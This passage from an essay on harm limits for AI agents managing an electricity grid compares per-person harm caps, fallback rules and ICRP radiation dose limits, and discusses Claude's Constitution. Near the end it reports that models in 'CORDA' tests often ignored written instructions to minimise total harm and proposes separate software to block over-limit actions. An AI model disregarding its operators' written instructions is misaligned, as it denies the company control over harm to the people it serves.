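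That seems right when the patient's loss is the same either way. But suppose the patient would lose 100 under option A and 90 under option B. Under this definition, A does a harm of only 10, which is within the limit of 20. If B also caused 10,000 flickers, an agent that minimised total harm would choose A. The limit would then protect the patient only from losing more than 20 beyond what was unavoidable, and the company should say so if it publishes the number.

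### Choosing the level

None of the arguments for a limit shows that it should be 20, but an engineer can at least calculate how much a given limit would add to the total harm. In the nightly version of the grid example, the agent's lowest possible total is 500 − 4L if the patient's average harm may not exceed L. Lowering the limit by one unit therefore adds 4 to the total, which equals the patient's extra weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this equality holds generally, and that each further tightening adds at least as much to the total as the one before. A company could use this to report how much additional harm to other people its limit causes.

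Lowering the limit has a different effect when it applies to each outage. Any limit from 0.05 up to just below 100 rules out option A and allows option B, so lowering it from 90 to 20 changes nothing in this example. The exact level matters only for jobs that do somebody an intermediate amount of harm, so a designer should look at those jobs when choosing it.

One floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest seems to avoid comparing people. Each person may lose at most a set fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could gain. In the grid example, the patient's best outcome is never losing power, which is 50 a night better than a coin toss, so the patient may fall at most 2.5 below the coin toss. The others can gain only 0.025 each, so each may lose at most 0.00125. These floors force the agent to cut off the patient between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, and it chooses 52.5% to minimise total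 harm. Because the rule measures each person's loss against their own possible gain, it protects the others from a flicker as strongly as it protects the patient from an outage.

The same paper describes setting the floor at the highest level everyone can reach. The method then follows the worst-off rule and uses total welfare to break ties. A company could use this idea to check a limit of 20 before adopting it. From its records, it could work out how low an agent could have kept the largest harm to any one person in each past job. If that figure was often above 20, no agent could have kept to the limit in those jobs, and agents would often have had to use the fallback.

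### Choosing the fallback

Kanwal and colleagues note that an agent with strict rules has fewer permissible plans as it considers more people and looks further ahead, and may eventually have none. A more careful agent will therefore need its fallback more often. The table shows whom the agent harms under each of four possible fallbacks when both options exceed a harm limit of 20.

| Fallback | 100 to one person, or 30 to another and 2,000 flickers | 100 to one person, or 30 to each of ten | 100 to one person, or 21 to each of two |
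|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total harm | The person facing 100 | The one | The two |
| Smallest largest harm | The person facing 30 | The ten | The two |
| Fewest people above 20, then smallest total | The person facing 100 | The one | The one |
| Relative limit | The person facing 30 | The one | The two |

Minimising total harm, as Beckers and colleagues' rule does when every option triggers its penalty, can make somebody suffer 100 instead of 30 to spare other people flickers. Minimising the number of people above the limit has the same result, because both options put one person above it and the total breaks the tie. Minimising the largest harm avoids this, but then the size of the group in the second column makes no difference.

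The relative limit handles these three cases best, though anyone who thinks the ten should bear the harm in the second column will prefer to minimise the largest harm. It needs more information than the other fallbacks, but the agent has to gather it only when every option exceeds the fixed limit. For jobs with three or more options, the relative limit brings back the cycles that the simpler rules avoid, so the designer would have to specify how the agent should break them.

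If a job can wait until morning, stopping and calling an engineer is probably a better fallback than any formula. If stopping would black out a district, the agent should compare the harms of stopping with those of its other options.

### How radiation protection combines a limit with a total

The ICRP had to make all three choices when it set its radiation dose limits. The limits apply to the dose that regulated sources add to natural background radiation, which serves as the baseline. The ICRP recommends limits of 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. Below these limits, the duty to keep overall exposure low still applies.

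This resembles the fixed limit with summing below it, and could be lax in the same way. An operator might reduce the total dose by giving one worker nearly 20 mSv instead of many workers a little each. The ICRP guards against this with lower caps for particular sources, called dose constraints, which restrict how unequally an operator can distribute the doses. They also leave room for a person's exposure to other sources, just as a limit on one copy of an agent would need to leave room for harm from the company's other copies.

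The ICRP doesn't apply the ordinary limits in an emergency. Planners instead choose a reference level in advance, usually between 20 and 100 mSv, and try to keep people's doses below it while reducing them further where they can. A grid company could similarly set a second, higher limit for nights when a line is about to fail, while still requiring harm to be reduced below that limit where possible.

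The ICRP also advises against predicting cancer deaths by adding up tiny doses across huge populations. Its reason is scientific rather than anti-aggregationist, because the effects of very small doses are so uncertain that the predicted number of deaths would mean little. An electricity company with only a rough idea of how much harm a flicker does could give the same reason for ignoring flickers. That reason would lose its force once the company had measured the harm accurately, but a moral objection to adding up flickers would still apply.

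### What a developer's guidance leaves open

A company that builds its agent on a commercial language model also inherits the developer's instructions to that model. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude has to weigh potential harms against the benefits of acting. The factors that affect a harm's weight include its probability, its severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, and whether Claude causes it directly.

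Severity and numbers are separate items on this list, and Anthropic doesn't specify how to trade one off against the other. A model could therefore follow the guidance whether or not it let enough flickers outweigh an outage. Anthropic also sets some hard constraints, which no instruction can change, but they forbid particular kinds of action, such as helping to create biological weapons. In that respect they resemble Nozick's side constraints more than a limit on how much harm one person may suffer.

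Two other parts of Anthropic's guidance are relevant to how an agent would apply a limit. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them, adding that some tasks are too dangerous even if only one user in a million would misuse them. It notes that thinking about policies can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic also warns that refusing, or being unhelpful in other ways, is never automatically safe.

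Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models, not for every specialised one, and calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Businesses that use Claude may restrict its default behaviour, so an electricity company could add a harm limit in its own instructions. But models in the *CORDA* tests often ignored a written instruction to minimise total harm, so they might not follow a written limit reliably. It would be safer for separate software to calculate the harm to each person and block any action that would exceed the limit before the agent carries it out.
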